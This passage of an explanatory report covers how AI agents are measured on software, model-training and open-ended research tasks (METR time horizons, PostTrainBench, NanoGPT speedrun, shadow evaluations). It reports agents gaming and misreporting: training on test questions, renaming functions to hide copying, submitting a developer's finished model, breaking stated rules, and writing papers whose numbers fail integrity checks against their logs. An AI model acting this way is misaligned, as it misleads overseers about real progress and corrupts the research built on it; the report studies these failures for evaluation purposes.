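METR also chose the 16 features partly because it expected them to be hard for the models of the time, so they may predict less about later ones. It isn't always obvious what will be hard for a model. In one experiment, METR took a task about finding a fact in a folder of research papers and gave the files meaningless names. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded 50% of the time instead of 34%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words,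 failed to find them, and guessed. Without that hint, it searched more widely.

The failures METR reviewed were often of this kind. Agents guessed how a piece of software worked and opened the manual, which was in the same folder, only after an error. They had particular trouble when they couldn't easily check an answer. Of 32 failed runs by o1, 16 ended because the agent gave up too early or submitted something without checking it. In 12 of its 31 failed runs, an older GPT-4 model repeated an action that had already failed, which happened in only two of o1's. Those models are now old, but the comparison suggests that horizons grew partly because agents got better at recovering from visible errors, though they still struggled with errors they had to look for.

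### What the maintainers already knew

METR's timings come from people who have never seen the task before. To find out how much that matters, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's code repositories and compared how quickly they were fixed by the staff who maintained it and by outside contractors from the same pool used to time the other tasks. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. One fix, for a missing folder, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before anyone could use it.

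The agents' success rates matched what their horizons predicted when METR measured the issues by how long contractors took, but were worse than predicted when it measured them by how long maintainers took. A 12-hour horizon could therefore correspond to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours of work by someone who knows the project. This conversion is rough because it comes from a few issues in one repository and from models released in 2024. It applies best to work that depends heavily on context, which METR deliberately leaves out of its standard tasks.

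The contractors often didn't know the tools the project used and had to look them up, while the agents knew the tools but had trouble with the larger codebase. New employees often don't know the tools either, but they usually learn them within weeks or months. Kwa and colleagues chose a month as the horizon to forecast partly because they reasoned that an agent able to do a month's work could also learn its way around a project, as a new employee does.

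Maintainers also graded the agents' work on these issues by hand, as they would a colleague's. A solution got full marks if they could merge it (add it to the project) as is, 0.75 if it had only minor faults, 0.25 if it needed changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. The easiest issue for the maintainers, writing simple comments in ten files, took them less than five minutes. The agents failed all of their roughly 30 attempts at it. Comments don't affect what a program does, so ordinary software tests would not measure their quality.

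In August 2025 METR directly compared automatic tests with human review on 18 coding tasks, and agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it. Code can pass every test and still be badly documented or hard to change later. A time horizon based on automatic scoring counts such code as a success. METR has people examine runs that look like specification gaming and corrects the scores. This catches agents that cheat on a test, but it doesn't catch code that passes without cheating and is still unfit to merge.

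Reviewing an agent's work also takes time. Maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a solution. Suppose a maintainer could make a fix in 5 minutes, and an agent gets it right half the time. Reviewing the agent's attempt and redoing the failures takes an average of 3.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 6 minutes, which is longer than doing the work by hand. The agent would have to succeed more than 70% of the time to save time. For a fix that takes 20 minutes by hand, an agent with the same 50% success rate reduces the average to 13.5 minutes. An agent that wastes time on short fixes can therefore still save time on longer ones, provided that review stays quick and its success rate doesn't fall.

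### Other kinds of digital work

Software might be a special case, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores instead of new experiments. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score, given how long the tasks take people.

Science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's own tasks all had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, two benchmarks that test using a computer through its screen or web pages, the horizon in March 2025 was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning.

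The computer-use horizon was growing at a similar pace, about two years behind, since a factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, which take just under two years at four months each. At that pace, agents in early 2027 would handle a computer screen as well as they wrote software in early 2025. Of the failures examined in the OSWorld paper, 75% came from inaccurate mouse clicks. Better tools might fix this fairly quickly, but it doesn't explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents can read a page's text and structure instead of looking at a picture of it.

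Outside the digital domains, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee, and AI has improved more slowly at driving than at software or computer use.

The time horizon does not work in some areas, because it depends on tasks that take people longer also being harder for AI. Answering a question about an hour-long video, for example, is hardly more difficult for a model than answering one about a short clip. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, o1 was about as likely to succeed at expensive jobs as at cheap ones, and METR did not know why. This result is awkward for the time horizon because one would expect higher-priced jobs to take more hours, and SWE-Lancer is close to the kind of work METR tests.

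METR also points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. How soon AI automates research or the economy may depend on the skills AI is slowest to learn. METR had data on very few of those skills and could not tell whether AI's progress on them would catch up or stay behind.

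### Disputes over the chart

METR's chart of horizons against release dates is probably the best-known picture of AI progress, and it has drawn much criticism. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. He criticizes the tasks as contrived and calls the people METR timed an exceedingly small and biased sample of their peers.

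METR concedes much of this. Its professionals were probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes tasks look shorter, but they had no context, which makes tasks look longer. METR also paid them in a way that encouraged them to give up early, and it left failed attempts out of the timings. Of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. METR paid the human testers for up to eight hours per task, but their time horizon by METR's own method was about an hour and a half, which METR considers artificially low.

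In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more allowance for these problems. Counting the failed attempts raises the agents' horizons by 28–47%. If the people METR timed were faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, it could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger testers, which would make the long tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

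The curve may also be the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent speed of progress may come from models crossing the 2-to-30-minute range. Outside that range, the usual assumption holds fairly well.

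METR's best defence is that a constant error in its time horizons hardly matters to a forecast. If real work is ten times harder than METR's tasks, every horizon is ten times too long, but with horizons doubling every 131 days, the forecast would be only about 14 months early. This defence fails if the gap between the tasks and real work is growing, as Ramez Naam says it is in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could do with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. A few months of data from one company can't settle the question, especially since staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve. But Naam is right to test whether the trend on METR's tasks also holds for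 real work.

Companies train their models extensively on tasks that a program can score, so progress on those tasks may not carry over to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. METR acknowledges that it is hard to build automatically scored tasks that don't overstate real-world performance, because that amounts to making more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do.

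The open-ended tasks in the November update are an attempt to get around this. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change of approach and said the results didn't surprise him. Designing useful tests is an ordinary part of AI research, and a model that can't do it would leave that work to people, even if it had a long time horizon on software tasks.

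## Agents that train other models

An agent could do well on METR's software tasks and still be unable to produce a better AI model. The direct test is to have it train a model and score the result. Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous amount of writing to predict the next piece of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but often continues a question instead of answering it. Post-training then uses worked examples and feedback to teach it to follow instructions and perform tasks. This second stage is a convenient test for agents because ordinary benchmarks can measure the result.

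### Ten hours on one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a base model, one Nvidia H100 GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on a benchmark. It used four small base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing the exact command that makes an outside tool run). The agents had internet access but no starter code or training data. They were not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the scoring software or submit a different model.

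In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 started training a model on about 200,000 coding examples. The job hit a time limit after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. Scoring then failed because a file was missing, so the agent downloaded it. After a final round of training on 30,000 examples, the model's score had risen from 0 to 37.3%.

The best agent overall, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1%, so the agent closed about 36% of the gap. The base models scored 18.1% without further training when they were given a few examples in the prompt and no chat format, so much of the agents' gain could come from teaching the models to format answers they already knew. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily this way,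 but thought that reaching 50% would take more advanced methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and learns from their scores.

The results varied widely between benchmarks. Opus 4.6 raised function calling from 1.5% to 75.9%, compared with 85.0% for the official models, but reached only 7.8% on creative writing, where the official models scored 70.2%. Agents sometimes beat the developers on function calling. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. However, Google had trained a general assistant, whereas the agent could give up other abilities to improve this one.

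Another reason for caution about the 89% is that the public copy of the function-calling test has a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max used it to train three of the four base models. A language model checked every run for cheating, and any run it flagged received the base model's score. The 89% should therefore come from a run that passed, but the checker can miss cheating.

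### Cheating on the test

Training on test questions is a form of specification gaming, which means raising the measured score without doing what the task was meant to test. In an extended set of runs, the checker flagged it 23 times across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times so that the model would memorise them. Opus 4.6 copied coding problems into its training data and, in one case, renamed the functions, which hid the copying. Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model after its own training attempts failed.

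Some violations may have happened because the agent forgot the rule. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it must not use OpenAI's models to generate training data. Around hour seven, after several failed attempts, it used them for that purpose. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

Opus 4.6 scored highest and also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but their results support this only weakly, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags. Newer models have not solved the problem. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose Opus 4.6 over Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 for further experiments on PostTrainBench, because the newer models either gave very different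 results from run to run or trained on test data.

In self-training, this kind of cheating would do more damage than a wrong entry in a results table, because a laboratory that mistook memorised test answers for progress could build its next model on a method that does not work.

### More time and more chips

Later in 2026, other researchers gave agents much larger budgets than ten hours on one GPU, and in some cases the agents closed the gap to the official models. *Athanor* (2026) describes a team of four agents that worked for 104 hours on Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the PostTrainBench base models, at a cost of about $12,000. The agents had to train one model to do many things well, without using a stronger model to teach it. Their model scored 67.3 on the tests they worked with, and the developer's own version scored 66.5. On tests held back until the end, the scores were 48.2 and 47.9.

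The 0.3-point lead on the held-back tests is too small to mean much, but even parity is a big change from PostTrainBench. Parity on these tests also answers the objection that agents win only by specialising.

Benchmarks may miss things that users care about, so *RSI Arena* (2026) used human feedback. In its second stage, ten agents had 72 hours and 500 GPU-hours each. The model trained by GPT-6 Astra matched NVIDIA's own instruction-following model. The model trained by DeepSeek's agent was 207 rating points behind NVIDIA's in the first stage and 35 behind in the second, while the median length of its answers grew from 61 tokens (words or parts of words) to 508. Short answers had held it back, so much of that gain may have come simply from writing longer ones.

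All these agents were trying to match results that developers had already achieved with largely public methods. Finding a better method is harder. According to a press account, Epoch AI ran an experiment around October 2026 in which agents with 3,000 GPU-hours tried to match a newly published training method they had not seen. The best agent achieved about 35% of the method's gains. These figures are second-hand, and without Epoch's own description it is hard to say how difficult the method was to rediscover.

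An agent did improve on human researchers' work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers there gave it 11,000 GPU-hours to find the best mixture of training data for a two-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. Its mixture scored 62.8%, against 58.8% for the best one the researchers had found with over 200,000 GPU-hours of experiments. The agent also challenged some of their earlier findings and discovered flaws in the benchmarks. It started from their results and only had to search for the mixture, because they had already set the model, the training code and the evaluation. But this was a real problem that experts had already worked on extensively.

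### The NanoGPT speedrun

Judging an improvement made by an agent requires knowing how hard it would have been for people to make. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, has unusually good records of this. Contestants train a small, 124-million-parameter language model until its prediction error on unseen text falls to a fixed level, and the fastest training code wins. Every run uses the same hardware, eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

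METR reviewed the records and found four that credited an AI agent alongside a person. All four were real improvements, but none introduced a deep new idea. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, an error people had missed for months. METR cautions that most of the recent human contributions were no deeper, and that nobody knows how much the people guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

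### What the same money buys

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon to compare agents with people at optimization problems like this one. It is the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people with a smaller budget and less with a larger one.

The horizon exists because agents usually make quick progress and then slow down sooner than people do. METR compares them to an apple picker who can reach only the low branches. A second run of a good agent would find mostly the same improvements as the first, so an employer cannot double the gains by running the agent twice.

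METR first estimated the human side. Two leading contributors had spent about 140 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8% faster. That is about 14 hours for each 1%. Using this and other estimates, METR settled on 16 hours, which cost $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded the figure to $2,500. If g(x) is the percentage speed-up an agent has found after spending x dollars, its expenditure horizon is therefore the x at which

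g(x) = x / 2,500

METR started six agents from the March 2026 record and spent up to $10,000 on each over five days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, and at $2,500 of human labour per 1% speed-up, it had found a speed-up of about 1.3% when it reached that horizon. Its final speed-up was about 1.5%, which would have cost around $3,750 in human labour.

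METR warns that the human cost is very uncertain and tried two other values. The table adds the speed-up each horizon implies, which is the horizon divided by the assumed cost of a 1% speed-up.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Implied speed-up | GPT-5.5 horizon | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
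| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

METR expects the assumed cost to affect the speed-up less than it affects the horizon. This holds in the lower two rows, because the agents had nearly stopped improving by then. If people are as cheap as in the first row, the agents lose almost immediately.

The comparison is probably unfair to the agents. METR included GPU time in their costs, where it made up 70–90% of the total for most runs, but left it out of the human figure. One of the contributors had also spent around 500 hours in a year thinking and chatting about ideas, and METR did not count that time either.

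The speedrun's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's were fit to merge into the project. The maintainer called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs", but liked GPT-5.5's new way of loading data, which the agent had found by studying how long each training step took. Both agents also used tricks that worked only for the speedrun's exact target error, such as freezing part of the model once its error was almost low enough.

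METR concludes that agents working alone had so far contributed little to progress in this contest. It did not test people working with agents, who might achieve much more. The measure also fails if agents no longer slow down sooner than people, because the two curves then never cross. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, the research would be automated under many definitions.

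### Better results from easier starting points

Newer models did much better in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a set of experiments that the AI company Prime Intellect published in August 2026. The experiments included 153 runs with 18 models on another version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time. The agents mostly worked on the optimizer, the part of the code that adjusts the model after each step. They had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and the longest run lasted almost nine days.

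The starting code needed 3,290 steps and the best human entry needed 2,600. Fable 5 reduced the count to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the 690-step gap. Opus 5 closed 53.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9% and GPT-5.5 8.1%.

These are the best runs. Prime Intellect usually launched at least three for each model and continued only the most promising. After a day, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, while Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5. The order of the top two is therefore uncertain, but both were clearly ahead of the weakest models.

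Fable 5's result looks far better than the 1.5% that Opus 4.8 achieved for METR, partly because the starting points differed. Prime Intellect's agents began well behind the human record, so an improvement of 690 steps was already known to be possible, whereas METR's began from code that dozens of people had already optimized. METR estimates that the first 18 NanoGPT records cost only about $200 of labour for each 1% improvement, because contributors were mostly importing known techniques. Prime Intellect likewise found that all the successful ideas resembled published ones and that no run produced a fundamentally new method.

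The same caution applies to Anthropic's test of how much its models can speed up code for training a model. The speed-up has grown from about 3-fold to about 52-fold. This is strong evidence that newer models are better at such work, but a speed-up that large is possible only if the original code was very slow. Prime Intellect notes that the test trains the model on a CPU, an ordinary processor, instead of the GPUs that developers use for large models.

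At least one general-purpose model has beaten an established record. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, agents tried to speed up the training of an image classifier that must reach 94% accuracy. Fable's best run cut the record time from 1.978 to 1.828 seconds, a 7.6% improvement, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it. As the title indicates, Fable also stood out for specification gaming, so someone has to inspect its code before trusting a record time.

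### Where the runs lose progress

A final score doesn't show which part of the work went badly, so Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored three parts separately in *Beyond Final Scores*. They tested seven models on 36 optimization tasks from the AutoLab collection, and each model tried every task three times.

- Framing measures how quickly the agent's ideas led to a good solution, and how good it was.
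- Execution measures how often its changes produced working, correct code.
- Feedback control measures whether it kept its best results and recovered after making things worse.

Execution scores were high for every model, between 0.880 and 0.967 out of 1. Framing ranged from 0.473 to 0.612 and feedback control from 0.772 to 0.928. The three scales are not comparable, so these numbers alone cannot be used to judge how good agents are at ideas relative to code. Framing is calculated from task scores, so a harder task lowers it even if the agent chooses sensible ideas.

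Differences between types of task are more informative. On model-development tasks, which are the closest to self-training, execution averaged 0.985, the highest of any category, while feedback control averaged 0.743, the lowest. Agents almost always got their changes to run but had trouble keeping improvements. On low-level GPU programming, feedback control was good but framing was very poor.

Language models also judged whether the best solution each model found for each task used a new method. Only three of the 252 solutions qualified as novel. Li and colleagues describe current agents as engineering optimizers rather than fully autonomous researchers.

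Lim and colleagues found a more specific weakness in 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. They distinguish an agent's strategy, which covers the training method, the source of the data and the order of the stages, from its execution, which includes fixing bugs and adjusting settings. Suppose an agent scores 55, its first strategy could reach at most 60, and the best possible score is 80. Better execution could add at most 5 points, and the agent would have to change its strategy to gain the other 20.

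Agents changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training attempts, or 2.1%. The strategy they tried first depended more on the agent than on the task. On the same problems, Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold usually adjusted the whole model, while OpenAI's Codex CLI usually trained only a small part of it.

Lim and colleagues call the agents reliable at execution, which is somewhat generous, since they could confirm that training had started in only 900 of the runs. But their follow-up experiments are good evidence that strategy was the larger problem. They gave Opus 4.6 a journal, a library of training advice and a second agent that reviewed its results. With this help, Opus closed 75.1% of the gap to the official model, up from 48.6%. It followed all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On one benchmark, it wrote a script for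 reinforcement learning, as the reviewer had suggested, but never ran it.

A human then told the agent to switch strategies partway through a run. Starting from the same saved model with the same time left, this led to a result up to 17.44 points better than when the agent continued by itself. So the agent could carry out another strategy in the time it had. The experiment does not show that it would have picked the right one, since the human decided to switch and supplied some knowledge of what to try. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes similar trouble changing course on questions that have no fixed score.

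The best agents in Prime Intellect's speedrun repeated borderline experiments, went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the code, and removed changes that had stopped helping. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but helped together. Weaker models often abandoned an idea after one unlucky run or because of their own bugs. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful technique because its implementation was wrong.

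Some of the newest models may be better than experts at choosing the next experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. On each problem, Sherburn compared the model with the best of at least two human experts' attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half as much computing for experiments to reach the expert's score.

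By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores show no such acceleration. The two findings are compatible because, when progress slows late in a run, a slightly higher score can represent a large reduction in the computing needed. If efficiency is the right measure, agents may soon let a laboratory do much more with the same chips, but if final scores matter more, the change is gradual.

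Sherburn gave the models their research problems, so the test doesn't measure how well they choose problems. The evidence on that skill is less favourable. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 picked correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing.

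### Whether small gains carry over to large models

Nearly all these experiments used small models because they are cheap to train. A frontier model can have a thousand times as many parameters as the NanoGPT speedrun model and a different design, so a change that helps one may not help the other.

Some improvements do carry over to larger models. The third NanoGPT record introduced the Muon optimizer, which developers later used in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest efficiency gains came from inventions that help more as models grow. Agents in the speedrun have mostly found improvements whose benefits don't grow with model size. A training schedule tuned to reach one exact error level faster may need retuning for a larger model. Faster data loading matters when the whole run lasts 85 seconds, but might save almost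 nothing when each step involves far more calculation.

Checking is also much more expensive at full scale. In METR's experiment, GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, each of which took minutes to test. METR points out that the value of a pre-training method for a frontier model may become clear only after millions of dollars of computing. At $1 million a test, 650 variants would cost $650 million, so an agent that makes progress by trying hundreds of small changes could not work the same way on the largest models.

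METR expects some frontier work to remain cheap to check, including parts of post-training and ways to run finished models more efficiently. Labs also test pre-training ideas on small models before paying for large ones, and agents can already do many of those tests. Choosing which small results justify an expensive trial is harder. At OpenAI, agents now finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but people are still central to the work.

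## Agents given an unanswered research question

Agents that train models or speed up code have a score to improve, but open-ended research has none. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced the shadow evaluation to test agents on this kind of research. An agent works on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors review what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

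### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one of the main AI conferences. The Personas paper, partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether people can describe and control a language model's personality by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Suppose a developer trains a copy of a model on cheerful text and subtracts the original weights from the new ones. The difference is a direction in the space of possible weights, and adding it to the model should make it more cheerful. The agent had to find a way to produce such directions, work out whether they are independent and can be combined, and test whether they affect a behaviour it had not trained for. A model's persona can affect safety, for example by influencing how readily the model games its training tasks.

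The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables. Given some rows with known answers, such as patients with confirmed diagnoses, the model predicts the answers for other rows without further training. If the new rows come from a different sort of patient, its accuracy may fall without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that detects a drop in accuracy before the right answers for the new rows are known. Standard tests also react to harmless changes, such as a different unit of measurement. The agent could inspect the model's internal workings, and its method had to use something specific to this kind of model.

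### Six days of work

Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 of credit for the model, separate credit for GPUs, a virtual computer and access to the web. They had five days, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six. They could start subagents and check how much time and money they had left. One subagent reviewed drafts as a conference referee would, seeing only the finished PDF, and three outside AI tools offered further reviews. The agents were supposed to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

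The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods. The first method gave some positive results, so the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It had hoped to show that traits carry over to untrained behaviour, but gave up when an early test found no effect. It then used its GPUs to confirm the negative result on larger models. Its draft scored 3 out of 10 in the first internal review, so the agent ran the stronger experiments that the reviewer wanted. One, a fair comparison with a rival method, overturned the paper's main claim. The agent declared the paper finished anyway, though its own grade was still below a weak accept. With the extra day, it spent nine hours testing one new method, which failed.

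The TabPFN agent thought of six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. It decided to write a paper about why the approaches could not work. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, it traced the crashes to a missing directory. The paper then went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject". At one point a test on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

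David Africa reviewed the Personas paper and Viet Nguyen the TabPFN paper, each as an author of the original.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

Nguyen's main complaint was that the agent had tried a few internal signals without success and concluded that no internal signal could work, which he called a "proof by example" fallacy. The paper also proposed an alarm that ignores the model's internals, but this largely repeated published methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data and 0.60 on real data, where guessing scores 0.5. Africa found the choice of traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) arbitrary. The agent had also trained the model on text typical of a trait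 and then measured the trait mostly by counting typical words, which could make its control look better than it was.

The reviewers praised the agents' literature reviews and first hypotheses, which resembled the reviewers' own hypotheses. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help. Of the eleven study collaborators who made predictions beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The median prediction for a weak accept or better was 30%.

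### The five failure modes

AI as Normal Technology reports that the team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs and identified five recurring problems. One was poor judgment about what a publishable result requires. Both agents used small datasets that they had generated or picked by hand to reject promising ideas and, later, to draw general conclusions. The TabPFN agent used data with real-world shifts only in its last experiments, to support conclusions it had already reached.

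The agents also responded uncreatively when reviewers found a flaw in the research design. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. In its last review of the Personas paper, the internal reviewer called the chosen traits "the friendliest possible case". A researcher might have started again with traits from an established personality model, as Africa suggested, but the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them. The internal reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but it listed fatal flaws next to minor ones, and the agents treated them as similarly important. They gave more weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer than to the internal reviewer. The Stanford tool was the most lenient of the outside tools and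 had recommended accepting early drafts.

A researcher with no better idea can abandon a failing approach and go back to exploring. The TabPFN agent never did this after its first fourteen hours. It could have given the problem to a subagent that didn't know about the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used subagents that way. Kirgis and colleagues call this ineffective backtracking. They concede that they may have encouraged it by requiring a paper and giving the agents no way to give up.

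Poor awareness of resources made this worse. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the two runs used only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, and Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents don't recognise this because they learned from text about how long tasks take people.

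The last problem was instruction drift, in which an agent acknowledges a rule early and later ignores it. One agent never used its single paid credit for the best reviewing tool. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The likely cause is that the instructions had dropped out of the text the agents could see, as probably happened when an agent broke a rule in PostTrainBench.

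Software could enforce a page limit or restart an agent that stops early. Getting an agent to recognise a dead end is harder, and Kirgis's coauthors disagree about why agents fail to do so. Some attribute the failure to a lack of creativity, others to faulty reasoning or to the agent sticking to its first conclusion.

### Objections and a repeat with another model

Kirgis and colleagues accept that two papers are a very small sample, but reply that careful grading takes an expert days and that the same problems appeared in all five of their runs, including two pilots. They also accept that the reviewers were not neutral. Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. But their main criticisms were about hand-picked data and unsupported conclusions, which the AI reviewers had criticised too. The team published the reviews and other materials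 so that outside experts could judge for themselves.

It is harder to tell whether the scaffold was to blame. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a *Nature* news report, includes the objection that the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter scaffold would solve some of its problems. OpenClaw also had a bug that forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. However, the agent with fewer restarts did not do noticeably better work.

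Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped with time and money left, the software had another model review the draft and then set the agent working again. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It worked with a real shifted dataset, a clear improvement, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. This result makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures, but it was only one run, in a scaffold the team had spent less time improving. A better scaffold helped Opus 4.6 a great deal on PostTrainBench's scored tasks.

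The original authors also had months and far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues answer that they took only one question from each paper, set the budgets with the original authors' advice, and found that the agents left much of the money unspent. They could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

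Even if the result holds for other papers, it may matter less than it seems, because AI companies might make fast progress by improving things they can measure while people do the open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on the kind of research they tested.

They plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation whose subjects include the prospects of recursive self-improvement.

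### Fifteen directions set by scientists

Several of the newer models have already taken a similar but larger test. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *Into the Unknown*, published in October, by asking ten scientists to suggest follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Most of the scientists had ties to US national laboratories. One wanted to know how much noise in a quantum computer would make the result of a certain calculation useless. The scientists also set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. An AI model turned these into detailed instructions and marking schemes, which the scientists then corrected.

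Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, which made 135 papers. They had the original papers, code and data, knew all the conditions in advance, and worked without a time limit. If an agent stopped, the software restarted it up to five times to check whether it had really finished. A paper had to pass three checks:

- Integrity: the paper describes work that the agent actually did, and its numbers match the logs.
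- Completeness: the agent has handed in all the required files and records.
- Sufficiency: the work reaches the scientist's standard.

No paper passed all three, and 114 failed the integrity check. The table shows how many papers passed that check and the average share of conditions each agent met.

| Agent | Papers passing integrity check (of 15) | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met |
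|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
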